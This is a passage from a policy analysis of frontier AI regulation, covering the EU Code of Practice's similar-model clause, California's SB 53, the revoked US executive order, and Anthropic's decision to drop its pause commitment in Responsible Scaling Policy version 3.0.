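2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards, and the tools and access it has.
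3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model then qualifies if:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks. The developer can disregard negligible errors, and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
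3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

Developers automatically count as knowing enough about their own models. They automatically count as knowing enough about anyone else's model only if they have access to everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A company therefore can't usually use a rival's closed model as its reference, and downloading an open model's parameters may not be enough either. The clause lets developers reuse what they have learned about a particular model, but not argue that a danger is acceptable because a competitor already sells a model that poses it.

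If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to arrange independent outside testing, give outside evaluators free access after release, publish a summary of its report, or update the report every six months. The developer still has to explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

The table applies these conditions to four kinds of change. The Mythos scores come from Anthropic's published tests, and a developer might use different benchmarks for this purpose.

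| Change from the assessed model | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A more concise writing style, with the same scores and safeguards | Lighter duties |
| The same model, newly able to run programs on remote computers | Full duties for hacking, because the new access could increase the risk |
| Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 | Full duties for hacking, because the score on one test rose from 61.7 to 76.3 per cent |
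| A new generation with higher scores throughout | Full duties |

A small change in version number can bring a large change in capability, as it did from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2. The clause would help with routine updates, but developers would have to repeat the full assessment for most new frontier models.

Chance makes the benchmark condition harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a new model and the reference model are equally capable, and each has an even chance of scoring higher on each of five benchmarks. The new model would have only a 1 in 32 chance of scoring no higher on all five. The developer can allow for small errors, but a generous allowance would also let through some models that are more capable. The Code requires a wide safety margin where the measurements are uncertain, so developers will find the clause easiest to use for models that are clearly weaker than the reference.

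Small increases could also add up. If a developer compared each update only with the one before, and each was 1 per cent more capable, the twentieth would be 22 per cent more capable than the model it first assessed. The Code seems to prevent this for models released since July 2025, because a reference model must have gone through the full assessment, which a model given lighter treatment has not.

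No developer appears to have said publicly that it has used the clause. A developer could use it without the public noticing, because qualifying models are exempt from the duty to publish a summary. METR (2025) included a section for the clause in a sample safety framework that companies can adapt.

### How the Code handles bad news

A developer that follows the Code has to write down in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine its case that a model's risk is acceptable. It has to update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if better tests suggest that the original assessment was wrong, or if the model or a similar one is involved in a serious incident or near miss. OpenAI's July break-in, for example, could oblige another company to reassess a similar model that had caused no trouble. If a model's risk is no longer acceptable, the developer has to restrict, withdraw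 or recall it as necessary.

Experience after release can also support easing restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, lists as one example of a safeguard giving a model to vetted users first and widening access as monitoring results come in. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office and signatories discussed in July 2026 how information from real use could complement pre-release tests.

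If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the clause on similar models gives the developer six months to find another or carry out the full assessment of any model that relied on it. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, so a developer could keep its lighter duties for most of a model's time at the frontier after the evidence justifying them no longer held. The developer would still have to act on an unacceptable risk it knew about, but it could go on without the outside testing most likely to reveal one.

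The Code takes some account of other available models. It does not require a developer to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. Companies may want more room to take other models into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office will accept marginal-risk clauses, which consider how much risk a model adds to what already exists, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This makes it harder for two companies to justify their releases by citing each other's.

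### California's review and the threshold Trump revoked

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model, but the law does not require any developer to withhold a model.

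By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to review the evidence and recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Only the legislature can change them. This is slower than the EU's procedure, but California's officials have to review the definitions every year, whereas the Commission has no fixed date for reconsidering its threshold. Both procedures mainly affect which developers the rules cover, and neither automatically loosens or tightens the duties for a model as people come to understand it better.

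SB 53 also covers changes to companies' own policies. A large developer can change its framework, even to weaken its commitments, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The federal government once had a similar threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order also instructed the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly, so officials could have adjusted the threshold as they learned more.

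President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration argued that it had burdened companies and held back innovation, but did not claim to have found that models above the threshold were safe. The order had mostly required companies to report information rather than limit access, so revoking it also removed one way for the government to learn whether limits were needed. When Trump ordered a new review in June 2026, he based it on tests of hacking ability.

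### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and it later led to the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4. It also implied that Anthropic would pause development or release if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

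The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on all its models, including those it uses only internally. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to discuss in the report how its risks and safeguards compare with competitors'.

Anthropic cited ambiguous test results, slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone when it announced the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller defence in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. It pushed many teams at Anthropic to work together to make models resist jailbreaks in biology and chemistry, and he doubts they would have succeeded otherwise.

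The next level was much harder to meet. People at Anthropic generally understood it to require protecting a model's parameters from theft by state-backed programmes. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down to a similar degree. He cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the best-resourced states was not yet possible.

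Karnofsky also described a "grey zone" in which a developer can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic had been in this position with biology since May 2025. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, he wrote of the risk that "we still lack compelling evidence that it is high either". Similarly, in the worked example, a model that failed the imperfect test should stay restricted even though it was still slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous, so a government that waited for proof would not act. Karnofsky feared that if Anthropic paused alone, others would think it was raising a false alarm and some competitors would see an opportunity.

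His other main argument is that the commitment distorted the evidence. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop training new models. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

### Objections to dropping it

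Anthropic did nearly the opposite of what Collman and colleagues had asked of companies in 2025. Critics of the change worry that flexible policies let companies justify what they already want to do. A commitment that a company can abandon when it becomes burdensome offers little protection in the situations people wanted it for. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer promise.

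Karnofsky also considered the objection that Anthropic could have kept the commitment until it had to break it. METR's original proposal for such policies had an escape clause that let a developer continue if rivals' progress created unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to prevent them, but the developer would have to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. Critics hoped that invoking the clause would cause useful public alarm. Karnofsky expected it wouldn't, and thought other companies would conclude that they could drop their own commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

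They may draw the same conclusion from version 3.0. An announcement that a company was continuing despite unacceptable danger would at least have given governments a clear statement to act on, while a general revision gives them less information about any particular model. But if Karnofsky is right about the pressure inside the company, Anthropic might have avoided that announcement by judging its models to be just below the threshold.

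Karnofsky's point about distorted evidence is the most convincing part of his defence, but it does not by itself justify removing the pause, because Anthropic could have let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 moves towards outside review, though Karnofsky calls this experimental. But an outside judge would not have solved the problem of unachievable safeguards, and might have forced Anthropic to pause sooner.

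Karnofsky wrote that the change came from what he and his colleagues had learned about the policy itself, including how hard it was to prove that a model was safe and how far away the required protections were. These difficulties made a long pause likely, and competition made Anthropic unwilling to accept one. Karnofsky allowed that slowing down might be a good idea if the company could be sure that others would do the same. He did not think catastrophic risk from current systems was high, but he wrote that a new view of the danger had not prompted the revision.

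### An outdated threshold and an abandoned pause

At least part of the reason for the EU's computing threshold no longer holds. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the final Code, they warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon no longer identify only the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

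Leaving the threshold in place creates paperwork and could strain the AI Office's safety unit, which the drafters also wanted to expand to 100 staff because it had too few people for its work. If hundreds of models come under the unit's supervision, it may have less time for the handful that could do something new and dangerous.

But a higher threshold would not clearly be safer, because developers now get more capability from the same amount of computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would then be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ in 2023. To supervise every model above a fixed level of danger, lawmakers would have needed to lower the threshold over those three years. Raising it makes sense only if they want to supervise the models closest to the frontier, as the Act's definition of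 systemic risk implies. A threshold based on capability, which the drafters also suggested, would avoid some of this confusion but require better tests.

Anthropic's pause commitment shows the opposite failure, because Anthropic dropped it before anyone had met its condition of adequate safeguards. Karnofsky himself saw no plausible way to have those safeguards ready in time for the next level. The old policy had required much stronger protection for developments that included a rapid acceleration of AI research. It is uncertain whether the speed-up METR found in October would have triggered a pause, but Anthropic had already dropped the commitment by then.

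Anthropic has still restricted itself. Six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy did not require this, and in August it paused some of its riskier training. These decisions support Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. But they held Anthropic back much less than the long halt he feared would have, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if caution meant falling behind its competitors.

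Anthropic is also still a signatory to the EU's Code, under which a developer may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for that judgement but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can therefore question a decision to go ahead in a way that nobody outside Anthropic could under the old policy.
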